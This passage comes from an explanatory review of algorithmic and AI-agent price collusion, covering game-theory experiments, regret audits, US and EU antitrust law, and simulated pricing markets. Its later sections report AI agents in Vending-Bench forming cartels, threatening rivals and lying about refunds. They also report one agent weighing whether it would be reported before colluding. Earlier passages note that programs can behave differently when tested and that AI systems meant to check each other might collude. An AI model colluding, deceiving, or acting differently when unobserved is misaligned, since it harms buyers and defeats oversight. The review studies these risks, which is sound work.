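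Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and let them rewrite the programs after seeing the opponent's code and the results. The experiment had ten runs, each with ten versions of the programs. The first versions analysed the opponent's code the most, and later versions did so much less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where past behaviour was available, the agents dropped the analysis and relied on that behaviour instead, using simple variants of tit for tat.

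Readable code did not reliably favour honest agents. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, but in an evolutionary simulation based on these results, both honest cooperators and deceivers could take over a population in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong ones, agents that maximised their own score took over from almost any starting point.

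Glass replaced code with plain language. One player, the dictator, reads the other's written strategy and then either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each of nine strategies implied for each recipient. "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. "Generous", which always shares, came eighth with 48.1, and "Selfish", which never does, came last with 40.4. Two other models each agreed with Claude's judgments on at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

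The result depends on more than the strategies. When Mirror plays against itself, its rule allows both players to share or both to keep everything, and the judge happened to choose sharing. A group in which everyone is Selfish is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Real agents would also interpret each other's strategies themselves, and unlike the judge, they would have a stake in the outcome.

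### Are real agents readable enough?

Much of the theory assumes that agents can read each other's decision procedures. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why this assumption fails for most modern AI. A neural network consists of millions of numbers or more, and another agent cannot work out from them what the network will do. Ordinary code is easier to read, but Rice's theorem rules out any general method for checking how arbitrary programs behave. An agent would also need some assurance that the code it has read is the code that will run.

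Partial knowledge of an opponent's program can be useless if it leaves room for cheating. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises its choice of program are those of the original game. For example, a seller's agent might charge High in every test a rival can run but have a hidden rule to charge Low in the real market. If both sellers can hide such a rule, the stable outcome is again Low–Low. This is a practical worry because some AI systems can already tell when they are being tested.

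Agents may not need to know everything about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency, or how much each program learned about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). Some programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that they faced a suitable partner. With one type of signal, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome for these programs at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. For programs that needed to be only 50% sure, 0.14 was enough. The results of a few match-ups depend on an unsolved problem in logic. If the answer differs from the one assumed here, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single sharp threshold.

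Some language models also respond to partial information about their opponent. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their opponent was to them before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six moved from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at some point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

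Relying on this would be risky, however. Kundu and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. An opponent could exploit such an agent by claiming to be similar and then defecting. FairBot is safe from this because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but nobody can yet prove this about a large language model.

A more practical approach is for agents to hand particular decisions to short programs that others can check. Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle here because it concerns programs in general, and designers can choose to write ones that are easy to verify. Lin and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which strategies are written as code and language models act as approximate interpreters. This could work for a narrow task such as setting a price, if a trusted third party ran the programs. For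 the agents that companies deploy today, repeated play is a more realistic basis for cooperation because agents only need to see what the others have done.

Either method can produce unwanted cooperation. Two sellers that published their pricing programs could reach High–High in the first round without exchanging a message. Duclaux and colleagues describe a different danger, that AI systems meant to check each other could cooperate instead, and they suggest that designers limit what such systems can learn about one another.

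## What counts as collusion

Two sellers that publish cooperative pricing programs can have the same payoffs as two fleets that agree on small catches, so the difference lies in how each agreement affects people outside the game. When the sellers move from Low–Low to High–High, each one's profit rises from 5 to 10, a Pareto improvement for the two of them. But the buyers' gain falls from 30 to 10, a loss of 20 compared with the sellers' combined gain of 10.

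High–High is on the Pareto frontier even when we count the buyers, because every other outcome in the table leaves at least one seller with less than 10. To call it worse than Low–Low, we have to add up the gains and choose a weight, w, for the buyers' share. High–High is then worth 20 + 10w and Low–Low is worth 10 + 30w, so Low–Low is better whenever w is above 1/2. The buyers could also make everyone better off than at High–High by paying each seller 6 to charge Low, which would leave the sellers with 11 each and the buyers with 18. But thousands of separate customers can rarely organise such a payment.

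So nobody can identify collusion from the agents' payoffs alone. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists telling collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem. Even the fleets are not a perfectly clear case, because people who buy fish may pay more while catches are small but will also have fish to buy in later years. Courts and regulators need something easier to check than what everyone affected would want.

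### Four tests

Courts mostly look for an agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) summarises the American position. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by recognising their shared interests, as "not in itself unlawful". Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, had given a practical reason in 1988. He thought such pricing was undesirable, but asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' probable reactions when setting prices.

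Another test is whether the price is supracompetitive, meaning above the one-shot equilibrium price of the same market. This test comes closest to what buyers care about. But to calculate that equilibrium price, the regulator needs to know the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices.

To identify collusion, many economists look for a strategy of reward and punishment, such as permanent retaliation. On this view, high prices are collusive only if each seller maintains them because it would lose by undercutting, rather than because it hasn't noticed that undercutting is profitable. To apply this test, a regulator has to find out how a pricing program would respond to being undercut. Hartline and colleagues point out that a regulator can learn little about this from a neural network's code. A program can also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

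As a fourth test, Hartline and colleagues propose checking whether a seller has acted in its own interest given its data. A seller passes if its prices are close to a best response to the market it faced. They measure this with swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. If both sellers charge High in every round, each could have earned 15 instead of 10 by charging Low whenever it charged High, so each seller's regret stays at 5 per round. If both charge Low in every round, their regret is zero.

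### How a regret audit works

The audit examines one seller at a time and doesn't require evidence of contact between sellers. Sellers can pass it even if their prices move together. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher, so each hotel's weekday price can be a best response.

External regret, which compares a seller's record only with the best single price, is too weak for this purpose. Hartline and colleagues show why with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer's valuation of each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the sellers would earn more in total at about 0.60 and 0.66. Now suppose seller 1 can recognise the buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66.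 No single price would have earned seller 1 more, because seller 1 would have lost the benefit of charging the two groups differently. But seller 1 would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and swap regret counts this missed gain.

Even without private information, some coarse correlated equilibria have high prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that these prices can be arbitrarily high. In the paper's simulation, however, sellers that minimised external regret reliably reached the competitive price.

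To calculate regret, the regulator has to know what a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. In the original design, the seller's program chooses prices partly at random and records the probabilities. If it charges a certain price with probability 1/20, each sale at that price counts 20 times in the estimate of what the seller would have sold by always charging it. This takes a lot of data. Under a formula Hartline gives in the 2026 review, halving either the regret the audit tolerates or the minimum probability of trying each price quadruples the number of rounds required. The method therefore suits online markets with frequent sales much better than, say, cement contracts.

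A later version of the audit, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), lets sellers take part even if they never want to try some prices. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes whatever would make the seller's regret highest.

A more serious weakness is that the regulator does not know the seller's true costs. Suppose a seller charges 10 and sells 10 units, when it could have charged 8 and sold 15. If each unit costs it 2, it earned 80 and could have earned 90, so it has regret. If each unit costs it 6, it earned 40 and would have earned only 30 at the lower price, so it has no regret about charging 10. The audit therefore uses the cost most favourable to the seller within a plausible range. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learners with high prices failed the audit when this range was narrow and accurate but could pass when it extended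 far above their real costs. They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry.

The audit also gives "in its own interest" a special meaning, because it compares prices while holding the rival's price fixed. A patient seller that sticks to High under the threat of permanent retaliation therefore fails the audit, even though it is acting in its own interest. Hartline and colleagues intend this result, since they consider a strategy collusive if it is a best response only because a rival would retaliate. In effect, the audit imposes the rule that Breyer thought courts could not enforce, that a firm should price as though its competitors will not react. The rule is more practical for software, because programmers already have algorithms that satisfy it.

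### Matching prices and mistakes

The table applies the tests to four awkward cases. Each entry says whether the sellers' conduct counts as collusion.

| Case | Agreement | Price | Reward and punishment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers stay at High for fear of retaliation, without contact | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programs set high prices because of learning errors | No | Yes | No | Yes |
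| Rivals share one pricing program | Depends on what the owners knew and did | Yes, if prices are high | Not necessarily | Usually, but some coordination escapes |
| A learner faces a rival that ignores it | No | Yes | No | Yes for the rival, no for the learner |

Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, as the hotels' weekday rates show. When the prices are also high and sustained by the threat of retaliation, they count as collusion under every test except the agreement test. This is ordinary tacit collusion, and economists and American courts have long disagreed about whether to call it collusion in the full sense.

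The tests split differently when high prices come from learning errors. Suppose both sellers use the same deterministic program. They always charge the same price, so they learn that High earns 10 and Low earns 5 but never discover that undercutting earns 15. Both settle on High. Researchers showed in 2021 that matched experiments like these can keep prices high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand with a faulty model and then charge the price it recommends. It finds that even when these sellers experiment independently, their prices become correlated and rise above the competitive level, without any threats.

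This could happen, for example, if a seller's model leaves out the rival's price. If the two prices tend to rise together, few customers leave when the seller raises its own, so the seller concludes that customers hardly care about price. It then doesn't learn how many customers it could win by undercutting the rival.

By the economists' definition this is not collusion, since a seller that understood the market would undercut. But buyers pay the same high price either way, and an owner whose program profits from a mistake has little reason to correct it. The audit catches such a seller, but it also catches harmless ones, such as a shop that has regret because it charges less than its most profitable price, perhaps out of kindness. Hartline and his co-authors accept that sellers who do not optimise will fail, and argue that a firm seeking profit has no good reason to use a bad algorithm.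 That is a reasonable defence of the audit as a rule for pricing software, but the audit is too broad to define collusion.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can be high even when no seller's algorithm makes threats or mistakes, so a ban on threatening algorithms would not be enough to protect buyers. In the paper's basic model, two sellers with no costs offer an identical product to a fixed number of customers, who all buy from the cheaper seller. A monopolist would charge 1, the highest price allowed, while competition brings the price down to 0.02 or less if prices move in steps of 0.01.

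One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm whose external regret per round shrinks towards zero. The other, which we can call the steady seller, never reacts to anything. A simple version, with very small price steps, goes as follows:

1. In every round, the steady seller picks a price at random, with each price between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. If the learner charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2.
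3. Since the learner's regret shrinks, it ends up charging about 1/2 in nearly every round. It earns 1/4 on average.
4. The steady seller is cheaper in half of the rounds, at an average price of 1/4, so it earns 1/8 per round.
5. The buyers pay 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 on average, although the competitive price is close to 0.

The learner could win more customers by charging less, but this would not increase its profit because the steady seller's price is so often high. The steady seller loses many sales by charging high prices, and these lost sales keep the learner's price up.

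The steady seller can do better than picking prices evenly. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability c/p for every p from c up to 1, and that it charges the top price, 1, with the remaining probability c. The learner then earns p × c/p = c at any price in this range, and a tiny adjustment by the steady seller makes a price just below 1 the most profitable for the learner. The steady seller undercuts that price whenever it charges less than 1, and earns c × ln(1/c). This is largest at c = 1/e, where each seller earns about 0.37 and the average price is 2/e, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure numerically. Their general proof guarantees the steady seller far less, about 1% of the monopoly profit, but it holds for any no-regret learner.

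Any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing leads to high prices, so the rival doesn't have to be sophisticated. The learner shares in the profit. If the learner also has low swap regret, the two algorithms can form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Neither owner would then gain much by switching to any other program, so a failure to optimise can't explain the high prices.

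*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that this should not be called collusion, because collusion requires choices by at least two parties, and here the learner competes normally while only its rival behaves uncompetitively. The audit distinguishes the two sellers in the same way. In the simple version, the steady seller earns 1/8 but could have earned almost 1/2 by always charging just under the learner's price. Its regret is therefore nearly 3/8 per round, while the learner's is close to zero.

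One could answer that the steady seller is not making a mistake, because if it undercut in every round, the learner would lower its price too and both would soon earn almost nothing. The learner's ordinary competitive response therefore discourages undercutting as a threat would, although nobody designed it to. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for regulation. A rule against coordination would apply to neither seller, while a rule about each seller's own conduct would apply to the steady one. Such a rule has to cover both sellers, because the learner's good behaviour alone does not protect buyers. Two sellers with low swap regret do end up pricing close to cost, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for two that use common algorithms such as exponential weights.

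### Shared programs and shared models

When two rival sellers use one program to set their prices, it can keep both at High without any threat, because it would only be undercutting itself. The reward-and-punishment test may therefore miss the most complete form of coordination. The audit detects it in this example, since each seller could have gained by charging Low.

The audit also misses some coordination. In the bridge game, each car yields two-thirds of the time both in the mixed equilibrium and when it follows the mediator who makes every outcome except the crash equally likely. Someone watching only one car would see no difference, and neither car has any swap regret, but both do better with the mediator's signal. If the cars were sellers and the crash were a price war that benefits buyers, the signal would let the sellers coordinate profitably while each seller's prices looked normal.

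*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs a market example of this conduct. Tests of price levels cannot detect it, and regret audits do not distinguish it from honest pricing. The paper also reproduced the mechanism with language model agents. In one of two set-ups, with the least randomness in the models' answers, the effect was 0.147 for agents on the same base model and 0.033 for agents on different ones. The effect shrank as the answers became more random. Since lawful shared infrastructure and a conspiracy can produce the same pattern in the data, the paper suggests asking instead how many independent decision-makers a market has.

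Shared models also make it harder to distinguish tacit from explicit collusion. Suppose two copies of a model set prices once, for different owners, and each charges High because it expects its copy to do the same. They exchange no messages, so the collusion is tacit by the usual definition. But tacit collusion normally works because firms watch and respond to each other over time, and these agents do neither. Their choices match because of their common training. When sellers publish their code, collusion that looks tacit may instead be explicit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that committing to an algorithm might count as communicating any threat it contains, even if the owners never speak.

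Intent is even harder to identify. Idowu and colleagues think it nearly impossible to prove whether a language model agent meant to coordinate or reached a profitable pattern by accident. The owners' intent is easier to investigate, because people leave contracts and emails. Two owners who buy the same model without knowing about each other's choice have no common plan, even if their prices match. If each buys it because the other has, and expects that neither will be undercut, they come much closer to an agreement. Intent remains useful for judging people and companies, but a test based on it misses cases where buyers lose and nobody planned it. The regret audit avoids the question by examining only what a seller did. An owner who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes the audit if the competitive one comes up.

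### American law after the Atlantic City ruling

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, decided on 29 July 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit considered whether sharing a pricing program amounts to such an agreement. Guests of several Atlantic City casino-hotels accuse the hotels of fixing room rates through software from Cendyn. A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw a hub, Cendyn, with a spoke to each hotel, but no "rim", meaning no agreement among the hotels themselves.

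According to the guests, each hotel fed its private prices and occupancy into the software, which combined them with data from competing hotels and recommended rates several times a day. The hotels could refuse a recommendation, but Cendyn required a special override and scored them on how often they used it. They allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

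American law requires more than matching conduct, so the guests also had to point to "plus factors" that suggest an agreement. One is action against a firm's own interest, which the court describes as conduct that "would be irrational assuming that the defendant operated in a competitive market". The regret audit rests on a similar idea, but it treats such behaviour as the offence itself rather than as evidence of an agreement. Casino-hotels have a special reason to fill their rooms, because gambling brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City in 2017 and rooms about 11%. The judges could think of no explanation except collusion for keeping rates high while losing guests. At least one other explanation is possible, that the software revealed the hotels had been charging too little.

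The court reinstated the case because the accusations, if true, make an agreement plausible, but the guests still have to prove them. The judges also addressed a warning that competitors might break the law merely by using the same spreadsheet. They said this case involves more, because the hotels allegedly pooled private data and each knew that the others were doing so. They borrowed a former Federal Trade Commission head's comparison: if a man named Bob may not collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

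Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several district courts had dismissed such claims, as had the Ninth Circuit, the only other appeals court to consider one. The Ninth Circuit's 2025 case involved Las Vegas hotels and the same software company, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* attributes the split largely to whether the plaintiffs allege that the software pools confidential data. Neither ruling makes it illegal for independent programs to arrive at high prices by responding to each other's public prices.

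### Europe's route through dominance

European law also prohibits agreements between competitors, under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty. Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, can apply without an agreement. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (adopted 3 September 2026), several firms can be dominant together through tacit coordination alone. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding and see whether the others keep to it, and they must expect to lose by breaking it. Outside competitors and customers must also be too weak to disrupt the arrangement.

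Algorithms could make most of these conditions easier to meet. The Commission expects that they may help firms with very different costs or market shares coordinate, and that AI may let firms observe one another in markets that used to be opaque. It therefore thinks algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

The guidelines' requirement for deterrence is weaker than the economists' test might suggest. The prospect of a return to normal competition, which for the two sellers would mean going back to Low–Low, can be enough, so the Commission does not need to prove a threat or an actual punishment. The learner's response to the steady seller might even count as deterrence, though the guidelines do not cover such a case. The Commission also does not generally have to show that a firm intended to distort competition.

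But only the abuse of dominance is illegal. The Commission's guidelines cover abuses that shut out competitors, such as pricing below cost to drive them away. Two sellers whose programs keep prices high may not be excluding anyone. The Commission could accuse them of charging excessive prices, which is a different kind of abuse. The guidelines' account of dominance would still apply, but they give no test for when a price is excessive. The Commission also concedes that it has rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

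Both legal systems can thus permit high prices that no one agreed on. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) recommends that regulators rely less on evidence of communication and more on statistical tests of how algorithms behave in use. Algorithms that pass would be safe from prosecution, while vendors that serve several competitors would face closer scrutiny. The paper opposes banning all information exchange between algorithms, since some may be harmless. Under such a scheme, a firm could show, without revealing its code, that its software competes, but the coordinated sellers in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* might also pass the tests.

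## Evidence that AI sellers raise prices together

The gap in the law on high prices that nobody agreed on matters only if pricing software produces such prices. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers set the costs and demand and can calculate what competing sellers would charge. Evidence from real markets is scarcer because companies rarely reveal how their pricing software works or even that they use it.

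### The standard laboratory market

Most studies use a market that the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello used in 2020. Two or more sellers offer similar products, such as rival brands of cola, and set their prices at the same time each round. They then see all the prices before the next round begins. A seller that charges a little more than its rivals loses some customers but keeps others who prefer its product.

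In the version in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, seller i charges pᵢ and sells

qᵢ = 100 × e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(4(2 − pⱼ)))

units, where the sum runs over all the sellers. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. The 4 reflects how similar the products are, and a larger number would mean that more customers switch over a small difference in price. Each unit costs the seller 1.

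With two sellers, the one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47, at which each seller sells 47 units and earns 22.3. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92, sell 36 units of each and earn 33.7 on each. The sellers are again in a prisoner's dilemma. If one charges 1.92 and the other cuts its price to 1.66, the seller that cut its price earns about 41 and the other about 20. If a price cut triggers permanent retaliation, sellers with a discount factor of at least 0.39 do better to stay at the monopoly price.

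To compare markets, researchers put profit on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Here, an average profit of 28 would give (28 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3) = 0.5. The index is below 0 if the sellers earn less than they would in equilibrium. It rises faster than prices at first, because profit changes little near its peak. For example, if two sellers both charge 1.70, halfway between the two benchmark prices, the index is 0.71. The index measures only the outcome, so a high score could come from a threat, an agreement or a mistake.

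### Q-learners that punish a price cut

Calvano and his co-authors gave each of two sellers a Q-learner that could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last round. The programs could not communicate and were not designed to cooperate. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with 1,000 runs of each. The index usually ended between 0.7 and 0.9.

To test whether the programs had earned these profits only because they had not learned to compete, the researchers waited until the programs' behavior had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round. Both then raised their prices step by step, returning to their earlier levels within several rounds. In most cases the punishment cost the first program more than it had gained by undercutting.

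This is good evidence of collusion by the economists' test. The experiment works because a researcher can freeze a program, change one price and watch what follows, which a regulator can rarely do to a company in a real market.

More sellers made high prices harder to sustain, as the theory of repeated games predicts. In the main example, the index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

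Later work has made the result look less general. Bichler and colleagues note that it depends on how the programs experiment, how the market is structured and whether the sellers use the same algorithm. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that the outcome can change substantially if Q-learners start out knowing that a higher price reduces sales.

### The wording of a language model's goal

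Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer replaced the Q-learners with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with two prompts, both of which told the agent that its top priority was the owner's long-run profit. The first also told it not to do anything that undermined profitability. The second told it to consider risky or aggressive options and reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation or retaliation, and neither told the agents that their competitor was a computer program.

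The researchers ran each version of the prompt 21 times for 300 rounds and averaged the last 50 rounds. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit came close to the monopoly level. An owner could easily write either prompt without thinking about collusion, so a regulator who read the prompts would find little to object to.

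Fish and colleagues then asked whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned price wars. An automatic measure of meaning rated 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt.

An agent's notes may not affect its prices, so the researchers also tested whether they do. They reset each run to an early round and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had originally. Fear of a price war can therefore raise prices, but it appeared in only about one sentence in 370, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

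The prices also fit this explanation. After one seller cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several rounds. The responses were stronger with the first prompt. This evidence is weaker than Calvano's, which came from forcing a price cut, because it relies on price changes the agents made on their own.

Fish and colleagues report the same findings with the much newer GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The findings also hold when demand is noisy or uneven, and when the two sellers use different pricing agents.

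*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same prompts and market, and found a weaker effect. The first prompt again led to higher prices, but while these were above the competitive level in 76% of runs, they were above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The effect of the prompt's wording therefore replicated more reliably than the high prices did.

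### Three sellers

Adding a third seller lowers the competitive price to 1.37, because each seller has more rivals to lose customers to. It also raises the monopoly price to 2.00, because an owner of three products loses fewer customers when it charges more. Undercutting becomes more tempting, so the lowest discount factor at which permanent retaliation can sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 to about 0.49.

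Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran this market for 300 rounds with copies of one model as the sellers. Their two prompts resembled those of Fish and colleagues. The table gives the average profit index for each model.

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
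| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | Not tested |

All three commercial models earned more than the competitive profit in both markets, but adding a third seller cut their scores by half or more. Sonnet's score fell from almost the monopoly level to about a third of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. These scores average all 300 rounds, including the early ones when the agents were still adjusting, so they are not directly comparable with results from the last 50 rounds.

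With three sellers, the ranking of the commercial models is uncertain because each average comes from only six runs. Sonnet's three runs with the profit-oriented prompt averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The prompt's wording had no reliable effect on these models either. Haiku even scored higher with the prompt that encouraged price cuts, at 0.35 compared with 0.02.

Most of the small open models scored below 0, but this is weak evidence that AI sellers compete. Llama's score with three sellers implies that it lost money on average, which in this market requires selling below cost. A company would soon replace a pricing agent like that, so the more profitable models are a better guide to what sellers would use.

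### How much the agents see

The same model can compete or keep prices high depending on the information its owner gives it. Bichler and colleagues began with agents that, much like those of Fish and colleagues, read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. In the standard market with two sellers, these agents charged close to the monopoly price. Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, ran each version five times, and measured the result with an index based on prices instead of profits.

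Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. The index fell to 0.13 in the design that differed most, where the agent also chose probabilities for a range of prices and revised them only every 50 rounds. Choosing probabilities alone made almost no difference. Individual runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

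The results fit the theory of tacit collusion, because an agent that cannot see its rival's price will find it harder to match that price or punish a cut. When agents saw full histories and the rival's prices, they discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes, for instance by planning to avoid a price war, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw only summaries of their own results.

In a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, buyers kept 95% of the total gains from trade when both agents worked from summaries, compared with 15% when both saw everything. Hiding prices may not keep them low, however, because an agent can still learn from its own sales that a high price is profitable if its rival keeps charging one.

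Prices in this market were not always lower with more sellers. In one run with three agents that saw everything, the price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, below the allowed maximum of 0.36. In one run with four, all the agents charged the maximum from round 74 onwards and split the profit equally. Two runs are too few to establish the effect of adding a seller, but the second shows that four agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

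### Agents that can talk to each other

Anthropic's 2026 study of groups of agents included a pricing game in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

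When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker than the messages in the private channel, because sellers with identical costs may also charge identical prices when they compete. Telling the two apart would require knowing how far the prices were above the competitive level or how the agents responded to a price cut, and Anthropic reports neither.

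Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation in which Claude threatened its rivals, is a longer and messier test. Its maker, the AI testing company Andon Labs, puts all the vending machines at the same location and lets the agents email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the simulation. The agent wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" after the price of bottled water rose to $3.

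In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a vending simulation for a simulated year. The models emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report.

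Sol's move shows how fragile such a deal is. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin on each bottle. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine, so a seller with a third of the market could hope to nearly triple its sales until the others responded. Sol still did not win, and Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

These cartels are explicit, so nobody has to infer an agreement from prices. But the Arena has no published competitive price to compare the agents' prices with, and stock, suppliers and refunds also affect their profits. The Arena is therefore better evidence that agents will propose and join cartels than of how much buyers lose.

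### The training behind the cartels

Anthropic blamed both the cartels and Claude's lies and threats in the Arena on Claude's training in business tasks and against hostile agents. Opus 4.8 did not have this training, but in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) it still joined cartels, though less often than earlier models. At least for price-fixing, this contradicts Anderson's report that the behaviour had disappeared. In the same tests, the model no longer lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

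In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion. It concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price. So the change in training seems to have reduced the problem without removing it.

Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, apparently to avoid punishment. In one case it called a deal "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing. Andon Labs adds that Opus 4.8 often recognized that it was in a simulation, and may therefore have treated price-fixing as harmless. An agent that sets prices for real customers might be more careful, but one that refuses only to avoid punishment could still collude when it expects nobody to notice.

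Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance.

High prices in the Arena can result from bad business decisions rather than collusion. Opus 4.8, for example, priced its Coke well above its competitors' and kept the price there after sales had stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning". The model lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

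### Trading agents

Learning algorithms can reduce competition in financial markets too. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that have private information about what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. A trader that buys a lot of an undervalued asset pushes its price up, which leaves less profit for everyone. The traders therefore earn more as a group if each holds back, just as sellers do if each keeps its price high. Without communicating, the simulated traders learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition.

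Dou and his co-authors found two ways this could happen. When there was little random trading by others, the algorithms could detect from price movements that someone had traded too aggressively, and they responded by trading aggressively themselves. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". When random trading was heavy, the algorithms could not detect aggressive trades, but they still earned high profits through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trades sometimes lost money by chance, and because the algorithms all learned in the same way, they all stopped making such trades too soon.

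The second mechanism involves no punishment, so the economists' test would not count it as collusion. Under both mechanisms, prices reflect less of what the informed traders know, so other people in the market lose. The study is a simulation of Q-learners and does not establish that real trading firms behave this way.

### Petrol stations in Germany

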